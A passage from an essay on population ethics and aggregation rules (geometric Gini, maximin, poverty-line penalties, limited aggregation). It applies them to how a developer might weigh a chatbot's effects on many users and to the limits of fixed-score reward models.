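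Geometric Gini weights double with each step down from the best off. With N gainers, the loser has a weight of 2ᴺ, and the gainers' weights add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1. The gainers together count for slightly less than the loser, so no number of one-unit gains can make up for losing 99 units, or even one. *LEMUR* (2026) uses such weights to assess how well a system serves several teachers with conflicting preferences.

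The weights block the trade because the gainers' combined weight can never exceed a fixed multiple of the loser's. This works only if the weights shrink fast enough. In our case, they block the trade if each person has at most 99% of the weight of the next person down. At 99.5%, 138 gainers would be enough for the trade to go through, which is fewer than ordinary Gini requires.

Unlike maximin, geometric Gini lets large gains outweigh a severe loss. If the others gained 100 units each instead of one, seven of them would be enough. But the rule works badly in large populations. Someone with thirty people below her has about a billionth of the worst-off person's weight, so her gain of a billion units would not make up for a loss of slightly more than one unit to the worst-off person. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if enough unaffected people have utilities spread across the relevant range, geometric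 Gini ranks outcomes as a version of leximin would.

Geometric Gini's rankings also depend on population size in a stranger way. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne compare two people at 5 and 5 with two people at 3 and 10. Geometric Gini ranks the second pair higher, by 16 to 15. If we copy everyone, the choice is between four people at 5, 5, 5 and 5 and four people at 3, 3, 10 and 10, and the rule ranks the equal outcome higher, by 75 to 66. Doubling the population seems irrelevant to which distribution is better, but because of a theorem discussed in the next section, it is hard to block the trade without some drawback like this.

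### Harsanyi's case against maximin

In our case the lowest utility falls from 100 to 1, so maximin and leximin both reject the change, however many people gain. They would also reject a change in which the loser fell only to 99.99 and everyone else rose to a million.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objects to this absolute priority. In one of his examples, a doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Harsanyi says that maximin would have the doctor treat the patient with cancer because he is worse off, while utilitarianism and common sense would favour the otherwise healthy patient.

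The example needs more detail before it counts against maximin. Suppose both patients are 40, and we measure their lifetime utility by the years they live. The drug would let the healthy patient live to 80 or the other patient live to 40.5. If the doctor treats the healthy patient, the utilities are 80 and 40. If she treats the other, they are 40 and 40.5. The lowest is 40 either way, so maximin ranks the options equally, and leximin ranks treating the healthy patient higher. But suppose the cancer has already lowered the second patient's lifetime utility by the equivalent of two years. The lowest utility is then 38 if the doctor treats the healthy patient and 38.5 if she treats the other, so both rules favour giving the second patient half a year over giving the healthy patient forty years.

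Harsanyi's other examples don't need this repair. In one, a society must choose whether to spend spare resources on teaching advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for it, or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who could learn little more than to tie his shoelaces. In another, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of a person with such a disability, but only if many talented people went without higher education. Maximin favours the worst-off person in both cases, no matter how much the others would lose. A developer who followed it would have to let the slightest interest of the worst-off user override every other user's interests.

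In reply, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, said that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples don't depend on scale, since a health service might have to choose between treating hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit greatly and treating as many who are hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before a different moral principle applies. Rawls could say that institutions differ from individual choices in kind, not just size, but that doesn't answer the larger versions of the examples, because health services and schools are institutions too.

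Rawls had also defended the priority of the worst off by appealing to Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as means. Harsanyi replied that we don't treat someone merely as a means when we give a resource he never owned to a person who needs it more. If that did treat him as a means, then satisfying his trivial need in a way that leaves others much worse off would treat them as means too.

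Another of Harsanyi's objections is easier to answer. He imagines someone in New York who has been offered an excellent job in Chicago but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of accepting is death in a plane crash, so maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, would keep them in a dull, badly paid job. This is a good reason not to use maximin for one's own risky choices, and it weakens any argument for maximin that relies on how people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. But Rawls distinguishes maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fairness between people, so we can reject the rule without rejecting the standard.

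Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation in some areas, such as setting income taxes, because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's utilities. He also thinks maximin would usually lead to much the same policies as utilitarianism. His examples show that maximin is a poor general rule, but they don't show that we should go back to the sum. Nash welfare, both prioritarian sums and ordinary Gini also let a large enough gain to a single person outweigh a tiny loss to someone worse off, and so does geometric Gini when nobody is between the two.

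### A sum with a floor

A floor applies absolute priority only to people who would fall below a certain level. The rule is to choose the outcome with the largest total utility among those that leave everyone at or above the floor. A floor of 20 rules out the change in our case because one person would fall to 1. If the worst-off person would fall only from 30 to 29.9, any gain larger than 0.1 to somebody else could justify that loss, so the rule also avoids most of Harsanyi's examples.

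The exact level of the floor is hard to justify. If the loser fell to 20 instead of 1, he would lose 80 units, and 81 people gaining one unit each would outweigh his loss. No number of such gains would be enough if he fell to 19.99, yet the extra hundredth of a unit can't matter that much. Near the floor, the rule also has the same fault as maximin, because it would not let someone drop from 20 to 19.99 even if everyone else's utility doubled. Above the floor, the rule only adds up utilities, so it doesn't protect people who suffer large losses but remain fairly well off.

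A floor may also be impossible to meet. If someone is at 10 and no option would raise him to 20, the rule eliminates every outcome and we need another rule to choose between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each person's welfare against a system that picks between responses at random. They show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. A floor of zero then means that nobody does worse than under random choice, and a developer can always meet it, if necessary by choosing at random. If we instead raise a common floor as high as possible, we get maximin as a special case. Random choice is a convenient baseline but not obviously a fair one, because a floor of zero does little to protect someone whom both responses would seriously harm.

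We could also give more weight to the people who need protection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited budget for learning people's preferences. It shows that maximising the unweighted average can leave a group below its minimum acceptable level even when the budget could meet every group's minimum, and that suitable weights can correct this. But the right weights depend on the case. If we give the loser in our case ten times the normal weight, his loss counts for 990 units, and the trade needs 991 gainers instead of 100. To protect him no matter how many people gain, we would have to keep increasing his weight as their number grew.

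## What must be given up to block the trade?

Every rule in the last comparison that blocked the trade had an awkward side effect, such as maximin's absolute priority for the worst-off person. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) proved that we are forced into maximin if we refuse to let tiny gains to many well-off people outweigh a much larger loss to the worst off, and also accept replication invariance and some other mild conditions. Under these conditions, we have to choose between the "tyranny" of the many over the worst-off person and that of the worst-off person over everyone else.

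### Five conditions

Let x and y be lists of utilities for the same number of people, and let x ≽ y mean that x is at least as good as y. We assume ≽ is transitive. The list k∗x contains k copies of each entry in x, so 2∗(3, 10) is (3, 3, 10, 10).

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | If everyone is better off in x than in y, x is better | (2, 4, 6) is better than (1, 3, 5) |
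| Pigou–Dalton transfer | Moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their positions, doesn't make things worse | (7, 5, 2) ≽ (9, 5, 0) |
| Replication invariance | x ≽ y exactly when k∗x ≽ k∗y | If (1, 5) ≽ (2, 3), then (1, 1, 5, 5) ≽ (2, 2, 3, 3) |
| Minimal non-aggregation | Some gain to a worst-off person makes up for some smaller loss to each of the best off, however many they are | (60, 999, …, 999) ≽ (50, 1,000, …, 1,000) |
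| Minimal aggregation | Large enough gains to everyone else make up for a small enough loss to one person | (50, 1,000) ≽ (51, 100) |

The amounts in the examples for the last two conditions are only illustrations, because the conditions don't fix them. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2024) states both conditions in symbols. For minimal non-aggregation, there must be two levels of utility, p < r, and two amounts, α > β > 0, that meet the following requirement. Suppose a worst-off person gains at least α and ends up no higher than p, while the best-off people lose at most β each and end up no lower than r. If nobody else's utility changes, the result must be at least as good as before. For minimal aggregation, there must be a population size at which, for any starting list of utilities, there are amounts γ > δ > 0 such that taking δ from one person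 and giving γ to everyone else is no worse.

Both conditions are weak, since we could set α at a lifetime of agony and β at a moment's boredom. Leximin satisfies all the conditions except minimal aggregation, while the sum and prioritarian sums satisfy all except minimal non-aggregation.

### From refusing the trade to maximin

An example with α = 10, β = 1, p = 61 and r = 99 shows how the conditions lead to maximin. In a move from A = (50, 1,000) to B = (51, 100), the worse-off person gains one unit and the other person loses 900.

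1. Make 10,000 copies of A, so that 10,000 people are at 50 and 10,000 at 1,000.
2. Raise one of the people at 50 to 60, and lower everyone at 1,000 to 999. By minimal non-aggregation, this is no worse.
3. Share that person's ten extra units equally among the worse-off half, so that each of them is at 50.001. By Pigou–Dalton, this is no worse.
4. Go through steps 2 and 3 another 900 times. The worse-off half are now at 50.901 and the better-off half at 99. By transitivity, this is at least as good as 10,000 copies of A.
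5. In 10,000 copies of B, the two halves are at 51 and 100. Everyone is better off than in step 4, so by weak Pareto this is better, and therefore also better than 10,000 copies of A.
6. By replication invariance, B is better than A.

The same steps work if a million people, instead of one, start at 1,000, so a single unit for the worst-off person outweighs 900 units lost by each of the million. We could make the gain smaller by using more copies, and the losses larger by using more rounds. This absolute priority holds only for people below p over people above r. Sakamoto proves that if non-aggregation applies at every level and to gains of every size, then leximin is the only rule that also satisfies replication invariance, treats people alike and counts any gain without a loss as an improvement.

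Minimal aggregation contradicts this result because it implies that, starting from B, some small enough loss to the worse-off person must be acceptable if the other person gains enough. If one unit is small enough and 900 units are enough, then A ≽ B, although the six steps showed that B is better. If the amounts are different, we can adjust the number of copies and rounds.

The proof works because copying changes who shares the gain. In each round, the worse-off half gain a thousandth of a unit each, while the better-off half lose a whole unit each. Few people would accept that exchange between two individuals, but it is acceptable under minimal non-aggregation because one person initially gets the whole ten units. Sakamoto gives a more general explanation. Under replication invariance, one person's influence on the ranking shrinks in proportion to the size of the population, and eventually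 becomes too small to protect her unless the rule gives her absolute priority.

### Weakening transitivity

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne show that a critic of summing can't block the trade just by denying that "better than" always carries over from one step to the next (transitivity), the reply that worked against Norcross's chain. Their version of the theorem needs only acyclicity, the condition that if each outcome in a series is better than the one before, the first is not better than the last. Unlike transitivity, acyclicity allows the first and last to be equally good or impossible to compare.

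Their version also doesn't assume weak Pareto or Pigou–Dalton, but it strengthens non-aggregation, so that any gain to a badly off person, however small, outweighs small enough losses to any number of very well-off people. It requires minimal aggregation in every population above a certain size. Both conditions now require the change to be an improvement, rather than merely no worse.

They illustrate the proof with 500 people, of whom 100 are at 0 and 400 are at 200. Suppose that a gain of two units or more to one of the worst off outweighs a loss of one unit to each of the best off. Then raising one person from 0 to 3 while the 400 fall to 199 is an improvement. Doing the same for a second person while the 400 fall to 198 is a further improvement. After 100 such improvements, the 100 worst off are at 3 and the other 400 are at 100.

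But the original outcome is 100 copies of (0, 200, 200, 200, 200), and the final one is 100 copies of (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). In a single group of five, moving from the final distribution back to the original takes three units from one person and gives 100 to each of the other four. If minimal aggregation favours that move, replication invariance makes the original outcome better than the final one. The 101 outcomes then form a cycle, with each better than the one before and the first better than the last.

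The problem remains if we ask what we may do instead of what is better. Suppose all 101 outcomes are available. Non-aggregation forbids each of the first 100 because the next one is available. Aggregation and replication invariance together forbid the last because the first is available, so every choice is forbidden. Someone who compares complaints one pair at a time can accept the cycle, but a reward model can't reproduce it.

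### What happens when the population doubles

Geometric Gini satisfies the other conditions but violates replication invariance, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the earlier example, it ranked (3, 10) above (5, 5) but reversed the order when we doubled the population, because copying people shifts weight towards the worse-off half. The last column of the table shows the level the better-off half would need, with the other half at 3, to tie with everyone being at 5.

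| Copies of each person | Weight on the worse-off half | Utility the better-off half need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 9 |
| 2 | 80% | 13 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2,053 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | About 2.1 million |

With only forty people, the rule is already close to maximin in this example.

These papers don't discuss AI systems, but we can infer how the reversal would affect a chatbot whose user base grows while the mix of users stays the same. Suppose half the users have a utility of 3 under the agreeable manner and half have 10, while everyone has 5 under the blunt manner. In a trial with one user of each kind, geometric Gini ranks the agreeable manner higher. With two of each kind, it ranks the blunt one higher, although each kind of user has the same utilities as before. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a small representative sample to find the right choice for all users, and growth alone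 could be a reason to retrain the system.

Merging two services could have the same effect. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) uses a condition called consistency, which requires that if an outcome is at least as good for each of two separate groups, it is at least as good for both together. Geometric Gini violates this, because two separate pairs of users would each get the agreeable manner, but the same four users as a single group would get the blunt one. Zuber proves that consistency, combined with equal treatment, a Pareto condition and a version of non-aggregation, also leads to maximin.

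A developer could prevent these reversals by sorting users into ten equal groups, from worst off to best off, and applying the geometric weights to the groups' averages. But the rule would then average one person's loss over a tenth of all users, so with enough users it would allow the trade again.

### A fixed number of gainers or a share of the population

Sakamoto asks how much aggregation we can keep if we give up replication invariance. The answer depends on whether the rule requires a fixed number of gainers or a fixed share of the population.

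The conflict remains with a fixed number. Suppose that a gain of 50 units to each of 100 people always makes up for one person's loss of one unit. Suppose also, as before, that a gain of ten units to a worst-off person makes up for a loss of one unit to any number of the best off. Start with 51 people at 20 and 56,100 people at 200.

1. Raise each of the 51 by ten units, one at a time. Each time, the 56,100 lose one unit each. At the end, the 51 are at 30 and the others are at 149.
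2. Divide the 56,100 into 561 groups of 100, and assign 11 groups to each of the 51. Give everyone in a group 50 units, and take one unit from the person to whom we assigned it. At the end, the 51 are at 19 and the others are at 199.

Every change was acceptable, yet together they leave everyone one unit worse off than at the start, which contradicts weak Pareto. The argument does not involve copying people or transfers between them, so giving up replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton would not remove the contradiction.

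Suppose instead that at least 1% of the population must gain, which is 562 people here. Taking 11 units from each of the 51 requires 561 groups of 562. On average, each better-off person belongs to between five and six groups and gains about 281 units, far more than the 51 they lost. They end up better off than at the start, so there is no contradiction. But the share can't be too small. At 0.1%, 57 gainers would be enough to justify each loss, and everyone could end up worse off again.

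Sakamoto gives a rule that allows this kind of aggregation and still blocks the trade. After rescaling, it ranks outcomes by

average utility − c × (total shortfall below a poverty line).

Let the line be 20 and c be 0.2. In our standard case, one person falls from 100 to 1 while everyone else rises from 100 to 101. The shortfall is 19, so the penalty is 3.8, while the average rises by less than one unit. The rule therefore rejects the change however many people gain. But if someone already below the line loses one unit, the penalty grows by only 0.2. Giving 50 units each to 1% of the population would raise the average by about 0.5, so the rule would accept that trade.

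For any given population size, this rule sums a function of each person's utility. Under any such sum, some finite number of small gains would outweigh a severe loss. But here the function changes with the population. As the population grows, each gain counts for less, while each unit of shortfall counts for as much as before, so the number of people who would have to gain to outweigh a severe loss is always larger than the population.

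Geometric Gini can't do the same. Sakamoto considers a milder version that adds up weighted square roots of utility, giving each person about 1% less weight than the next worse-off person. It still ranks a million people at utility 100 above a population with one person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300, so a ten-unit loss to one person outweighs tripling the utility of 999,000 others.

The rule with a poverty line can still favor severely harming one person to benefit people who are already well off. A later version of the paper applies it to a country called Omelas, after Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With the line at zero and c at 0.25, the rule favors lowering one person from 0 to −100 to raise everyone else from 100 to 200. Sakamoto calls this judgment morbid and suggests capping the value of high utilities, but a cap would make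 further gains to well-off people almost worthless.

The result also depends on whom we count. Suppose one of ten people falls from 20 to 10, and the other nine, who are all above the line, gain four units each. The average rises by 2.6 and the penalty is 2, so the rule accepts the change. If we add ten people whom the change doesn't affect, the average rises by only 1.3 and the rule rejects it. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) identifies the need to take unaffected people into account as a general consequence of relaxing replication invariance. A developer would have to decide whether the population is its users, everyone in the country or everyone alive.

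### The cheapest condition to drop

Giving up weak Pareto doesn't help, since Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne reach a contradiction without it. Dropping Pigou–Dalton helps only if we also limit non-aggregation to gains of some minimum size. Fleurbaey and colleagues sketch such a rule, which first compares how many people are below, say, 10 units, then how many are below 20, and so on. Perversely, under this rule, moving one unit from someone at 10 to someone at 0 makes the outcome worse, because it leaves two people below 10 instead of one.

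Another option is to weaken minimal aggregation so that it no longer applies between people on opposite sides of a poverty line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe rules that minimise the total shortfall below the line, giving more weight to the worse off, and break ties with a prioritarian sum. These rules satisfy replication invariance, so enlarging the population by replication doesn't change how they rank outcomes. But a tiny gain to one person just below the line would justify lowering everyone else from great comfort to the line. Small gains can also still outweigh a severe loss among people below the line. With a line at 20 and no extra weight for the worse off, 19 people rising from 10 to 11 would outweigh one person falling from 19 to 1.

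Giving up replication invariance avoids such absolute priority. One reason to give it up is that, as Fleurbaey and colleagues observe, the same degree of inequality may be more alarming in a large population because more people are badly off. But more people are also well off, and it isn't obvious why only the number of badly off people should count. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling, whereas Asheim and Zuber think it may not be so appealing. A developer has a strong practical reason to keep it, because without it the choice between two manners would depend on the number of users as well as on how the manners affect them.

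We give up less if we keep all five conditions but require non-aggregation only up to the largest population the system could affect. Suppose a sum counts every unit below some level 100 times. A loss of 1,000 units below that level then outweighs a gain of a ten-thousandth of a unit for each of 800 million users above it, by 100,000 to 80,000. A gain of more than 100 units to one person above the level still outweighs a loss of one unit below it. But if each of the 800 million users gained a whole unit, we would have to count the lower units more than 800,000 times for the 1,000-unit loss to outweigh the gains. One person's loss of a single lower unit would then outweigh a gain of 800,000 units to somebody better off.

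The weight needed therefore depends on whether the number of victims grows with the number of beneficiaries. In the chatbot example, seven people lose 1,000 units for every 9,993 who gain one. If those losses fall below the chosen level, giving them a weight of 1.5 is enough to reject the agreeable manner, whether the chatbot has ten thousand users or 800 million. The theorem's hardest cases have a single victim and a growing number of beneficiaries, as when more and more people watch football while Jones is in pain. A developer who gives up the guarantee that Jones is protected however many people watch can still use an ordinary weighted sum to protect a fixed proportion of users.

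## Can a rule count only the claims that are large enough?

An ordinary weighted sum still leaves Jones in pain if enough people are watching the match. We could protect him whatever the size of the audience, without giving the worst-off person priority over everyone else, by changing which claims we add up. Many people think we should save a million people from paralysis rather than one from death, but should save one person from death rather than any number from headaches. Limited aggregation fits both judgments by letting us add up smaller claims against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size.

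Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out in steps that amount to this procedure:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being depends on the choice.
2. Treat a person's claim as stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
3. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, meaning one that we can't satisfy as well. If the claim is strong enough by comparison, it is relevant. If not, ignore it.
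4. Choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims.

Suppose that a claim to be saved from a harm has a strength of 100 for death, 10 for losing a limb, 1 for losing a finger and 0.01 for a headache. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. These figures are invented, and most of the examples below use them to restate published cases.

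- We can save one person from death or a billion from headaches. The headaches add up to 10 million, but each is far too weak to be relevant, so we should save the life.
- We can save one person from death or eleven from losing a limb. The limbs are relevant and win by 110 to 100. If there were only nine, we should save the life.
- In the earlier case of ninety people and ten, each of the ninety gains 0.1 from manner A and each of the ten loses 0.8. If we measure claims by size alone, the smaller ones are an eighth as strong as the larger, so they count, and the principle favours manner A, just as summing does.

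Voorhoeve treats a smaller claim as relevant to a larger one if a person may put her own smaller claim ahead of a stranger's larger one, and Steuwer adopts the same test in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. If you could save either your own legs from paralysis or a stranger's life, you would plausibly be allowed to save your legs, so a claim against paralysis is relevant to a claim against death. But you could not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. People with headaches should therefore agree that the stranger comes first, and they can't complain when a rescuer makes the choice they should have made. A utilitarian can reply that this shows only that nobody may put her own headache first, and doesn't settle what to do when a billion headaches are at stake.

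Steuwer also explains why simpler ways of fitting both judgments fail. If we gave death infinite weight, no number of headaches could outweigh it, but neither could any number of cases of paralysis. If we instead capped the total value of preventing each kind of harm, then once we were saving enough people from a serious disability, saving one more would add so little value that we would have to cure somebody's headache instead.

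### What happens with a third option?

Suppose a life counts for 100, a limb for 10 and a finger for 1, but a finger is too small to count against a life. We can save one life, eleven limbs or 111 fingers. Under this principle, we should save the limbs over the life (110 to 100), the fingers over the limbs (111 to 110), and the life over the fingers, because the fingers don't count against it. Each option loses to another, so the principle violates transitivity.

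Voorhoeve compares every claim with the strongest competing claim among all the available options. If saving the life is an option, we should ignore the fingers and save the limbs. But if someone else rescues the dying person first, only the limbs and fingers remain, and we should save the fingers. Our choice between limbs and fingers therefore depends on an option we reject.

Voorhoeve and Kamm defend this by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to save other people's fingers, but not to save their limbs. Saving the fingers while someone dies is therefore a different act from saving them when no life is at stake. Tomlin finds this reply convincing. He points out that even utilitarians can choose in a cycle if, for example, one candidate for some good would be especially miserable about losing to a particular rival.

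Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, objects that we shouldn't ignore weak claims altogether just because a much stronger one is on the menu. Suppose a life counts for 100, a limb for 10 and a finger for 1, and we can save one life, twenty limbs, or nineteen limbs and 100 fingers. The third option beats the first by 190 to 100 even without the fingers, and it beats the second by 290 to 200 with them. The whole-menu rule ignores the fingers because a life is on the menu, so it chooses the twenty limbs. Mann thinks the third option is right, since we can respect the dying person by not counting fingers against her life and still count them against limbs.

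Mann proposes comparing options only in pairs and choosing one that loses to no other. If every option loses to another, as with the life, the limbs and the fingers, we count what still favors each option against the one that beats it. This gives 100 for the life against the limbs, 110 for the limbs against the fingers, and nothing for the fingers against the life. The limbs have the highest figure, so we should save them. If an option loses to several others, we use its lowest figure from those comparisons. Mann's rule gives plausible answers in these cases, but it still switches from the fingers to the limbs when the life is added as an option.

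Comparing pairs also avoids ambiguity about how strong a claim is. Suppose well-being runs from 0 for death to 100 for full health, and a headache lowers it by one unit.

| Option | One person | A million others |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 99 |
| Second | 0 | 100 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

With only the first two options, limited aggregation favours the first, because we should not let someone die to cure headaches. But suppose we add the third option and measure each person's claim from her worst possible outcome. Each of the million now has a claim of 99 to the first option and 100 to the second. All of these claims are large enough to count, so the second option wins by 100,000,000 to 99,000,100. Nobody would choose the third option, but its presence would make us let one person die to cure headaches. If we compare the first two options directly, each of the million has a claim of only one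 unit, which is too small to count, and we save the life.

### Which claim sets the standard?

Even with only two options, one group may contain people with very different claims. Tomlin points out that "the strongest competing claim" could then mean the strongest claim in the other group or the strongest in either group. He tests each reading by adding people to a simple case.

| Strongest claim taken from | Group A | Group B | Whom to save |
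|---|---|---|---|
| The other group | 1 life | 11 limbs | B, by 110 to 100 |
| The other group | 1 life, 11 fingers | 11 limbs, 1 billion fingers | A, by 111 to 110 |
| Either group | 111 fingers | 11 limbs | A, by 111 to 110 |
| Either group | 111 fingers, 1 life | 11 limbs | B, by 110 to 100 |

If a claim counts only when it is large enough relative to the strongest claim in the other group, the eleven fingers in group A count because they compete with limbs, but the billion fingers in group B don't because they compete with a life. This violates Tomlin's principle that equal claims deserve equal consideration. If claims are instead compared with the strongest claim in either group, a lifeboat crew on its way to group A must turn round on hearing that someone there is also dying. This violates his principle that adding a claim to a group can't make the group less worth saving.

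If we instead count everyone's fingers as soon as anyone's finger counts, a dying person can lose her life because someone with a minor injury joins her group. Suppose we are about to save her rather than 200 fingers, and someone who would lose a finger joins her. His finger competes only with other fingers, so it counts, and therefore all of them do. We must now save the 200 fingers, by 200 to 101. Tomlin doubts that any standard satisfies both of his principles, and he gave up this form of limited aggregation. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) argues that its logic is sound and defends the interpretation in which the other group sets the standard.

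Tomlin also argues that the principle doesn't apply directly to budgets. Suppose a hospital can save one dying patient cheaply and still have money to treat either a few severe impairments at great expense or many mild ones cheaply. If we ignored the mild impairments because someone was dying, the hospital would spend the remaining money on the severe ones, even though the dying patient was already safe.

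### Matching claims one against another

Tomlin and Aart van Gils later developed a version called Sequential Claims-Matching in *Relevance Rides Again?*. We take the strongest claim and look for enough relevant claims on the other side to match it, rather than deciding at the start which claims count. We then do the same for the strongest claim left, until only one side has claims left over. In the lifeboat case, ten limbs match the life, ten fingers match the eleventh limb, and 101 fingers are left, so the crew should carry on towards group A.

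But matching can make the choice between two lives depend on a trivial claim. In an example of Kamm's, we can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. The two lives match, so we would save the second person because we could also cure the sore throat.

The philosopher Joe Horton found a more serious problem in 2018. In his example, we first choose between saving one life and saving 1,000 fingers, and we should save the life. We then add people who would each lose a limb, twenty to the dying person's group and eleven to the other. If we match the life first, ten of the other group's eleven limbs match it. The eleventh matches one of the twenty limbs, and 190 fingers match the remaining nineteen. That leaves 810 fingers unmatched, so under this rule we should let the person die, although we added more to her group than to the other.

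Steuwer prevents this with a veto. Someone with a strong claim can exclude any kind of claim too weak to be relevant to hers, if counting it would stop us from saving her. The dying person can therefore exclude the fingers, and her group wins with a life and twenty limbs against eleven limbs. The veto also excludes the sore throat. In the lifeboat case, counting the fingers helps the dying person, so she has no reason to exclude them.

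Steuwer accepts that his rule still has an odd result. Saving one life and eleven fingers beats saving eleven limbs, by 111 to 110. If we add one dying person to each group, the new person in the second group can veto the fingers, and that group wins by 210 to 200. Steuwer defends the reversal by arguing that, before the addition, nobody in the second group had a claim strong enough to make it disrespectful to count fingers against it.

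### Merging groups

Horton presented his problem as half of a dilemma, in which supporters of limited aggregation must either let such additions reverse the verdict or accept a reversal when two pairs of groups merge. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart thinks that supporters can avoid the first result, which would be devastating, and that the second is harmless even though they can't avoid it.

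Suppose a hospital has to make two separate choices between wards:

| Choice | Ward | Ward | Whom to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 1 life | B: 11 limbs | B, by 110 to 100 |
| Second | C: 20 limbs | D: 1,000 fingers | D, by 1,000 to 200 |

Administrators then merge A with C and B with D. The choice is now between a life plus twenty limbs and eleven limbs plus 1,000 fingers, the case we just discussed. To avoid the first half of the dilemma, we must treat A and C, the two wards that lost.

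Hart shows that every version of limited aggregation faces a reversal like this. We could have paired A with D and C with B. Ward A would then win because fingers don't count against a life, and ward C would win by twenty limbs to eleven. These pairs support A and C, while the original pairs support B and D, so whichever merged ward we choose, we contradict one set of pairs.

Hart argues that this isn't surprising, because the value of a combination often differs from what its parts suggest. One bookend is worth little without the other, and a football team can lose even if each of its players is better than his opposite number. When wards merge, people's claims compete with new ones. Hart's own rule matches claims with the closest relevant claims first. The eleven limbs in the second group then match eleven of the twenty in the first, and nothing remains that could match the life. This is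 easier to explain to the losers, since we can tell someone that we could not save her leg because we were saving other people's legs, rather than fingers.

Horton objects that, on this view, whom we should save could depend on the length of our arms. In the example, the buttons for A and B are on our left, those for C and D are on our right, and we may press one on each side. If we can't reach both sides at once, we seem to face two choices and should press B, then D. If our arms were slightly longer, we could press A and C together. Hart replies that reach is irrelevant and that what matters is whether one choice restricts the other, as it does when wards merge. This answers the objection about arm length, but when the choices are independent we still end up saving B and D, which would be wrong if the only alternative were A and C.

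### Risk and repeated choices

It seems acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure another person's headache. But Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, points out that if we keep taking such risks, somebody will probably die. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses risk to argue that no form of limited aggregation can be adequate. In one of his cases, we walk down a corridor past, say, a billion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery with a billion tickets. At the end, the holder of the winning ticket dies. Each press seems as acceptable as driving to the shop for someone's aspirin. But if we press every button, we are certain to kill one person in exchange for curing a billion headaches, which limited aggregation forbids.

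Whether it forbids this depends on when we judge people's claims. If we judge them beforehand, or *ex ante*, we look at each person's prospects and reduce a possible loss in proportion to its probability. Each ticket holder has a claim of 100 divided by a billion, which is far weaker than the 0.01 for a headache. We may therefore press every button, which removes the conflict, but we have agreed to trade a life for headaches as long as we don't know whose life it is. If we judge claims afterward, or *ex post*, we look at how people end up. Someone will have a claim of 100, so we may not press every button. But a single press will almost certainly kill nobody, so it still seems acceptable, and the conflict remains.

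The two approaches also disagree about the agreeable chatbot if all 10,000 users are equally at risk. Before the fact, every user can expect to gain, so nobody has a claim against it. After the fact, gains of one unit each are too small to count against the seven severe losses. But if only the 70 users prone to mania are at risk, gains of one unit are too small to count even before the fact, so both approaches favour the blunt manner.

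Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that Horton's argument doesn't need risk. Suppose we know that we will face three choices, each between two new groups of people:

| Day | One group | Other group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 limbs | The limbs |
| Tuesday | 80 limbs | 1,600 fingers | The fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | The life |

If we follow limited aggregation each day, we save one life, 40 limbs and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would save twice as many of each.

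Wu replies that the argument combines two ways of choosing over time. From the immediate perspective, only the people today's choice affects give us reasons today, so we save the limbs on Monday. From the planning perspective, we pick the best sequence of choices, so we save the two lives. Limited aggregation leads to contradiction only if we have to follow both perspectives. Wu argues that other plausible judgments conflict in the same way. If a machine gives you electric shocks, and you receive $10,000 each time you turn it up by one barely noticeable step, each step seems worth taking. But after 1,000 steps you have $10 million and are in excruciating pain.

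Horton objects to both perspectives. If we could save all three groups at once on Monday, we would choose the larger numbers, so it seems absurd to save half as many because the choices fall on different days. But if we plan ahead, whom we should save on Monday may depend on whether we will die of a weak heart before Tuesday. Wu answers that each objection assumes the other perspective. This answers the charge of contradiction well, but supporters of limited aggregation still have to accept one of the two results, while supporters of summing avoid both because they reach the same answer from either perspective. A developer who approves updates one at a time could do only half as much good as the rejected updates would have done, so planning ahead seems better if she knows which decisions are coming.

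### A fixed score for each output

A standard reward model scores a response from the prompt and the response alone, so it can't reproduce a choice that depends on which other responses are available. Suppose one response would save the life, another the eleven limbs, and a third the 111 fingers. If only the last two are available, the one that saves the fingers must score higher than the one that saves the limbs, but if all three are available, that order must reverse. The model can't meet both requirements because it gives each response the same score in both cases.

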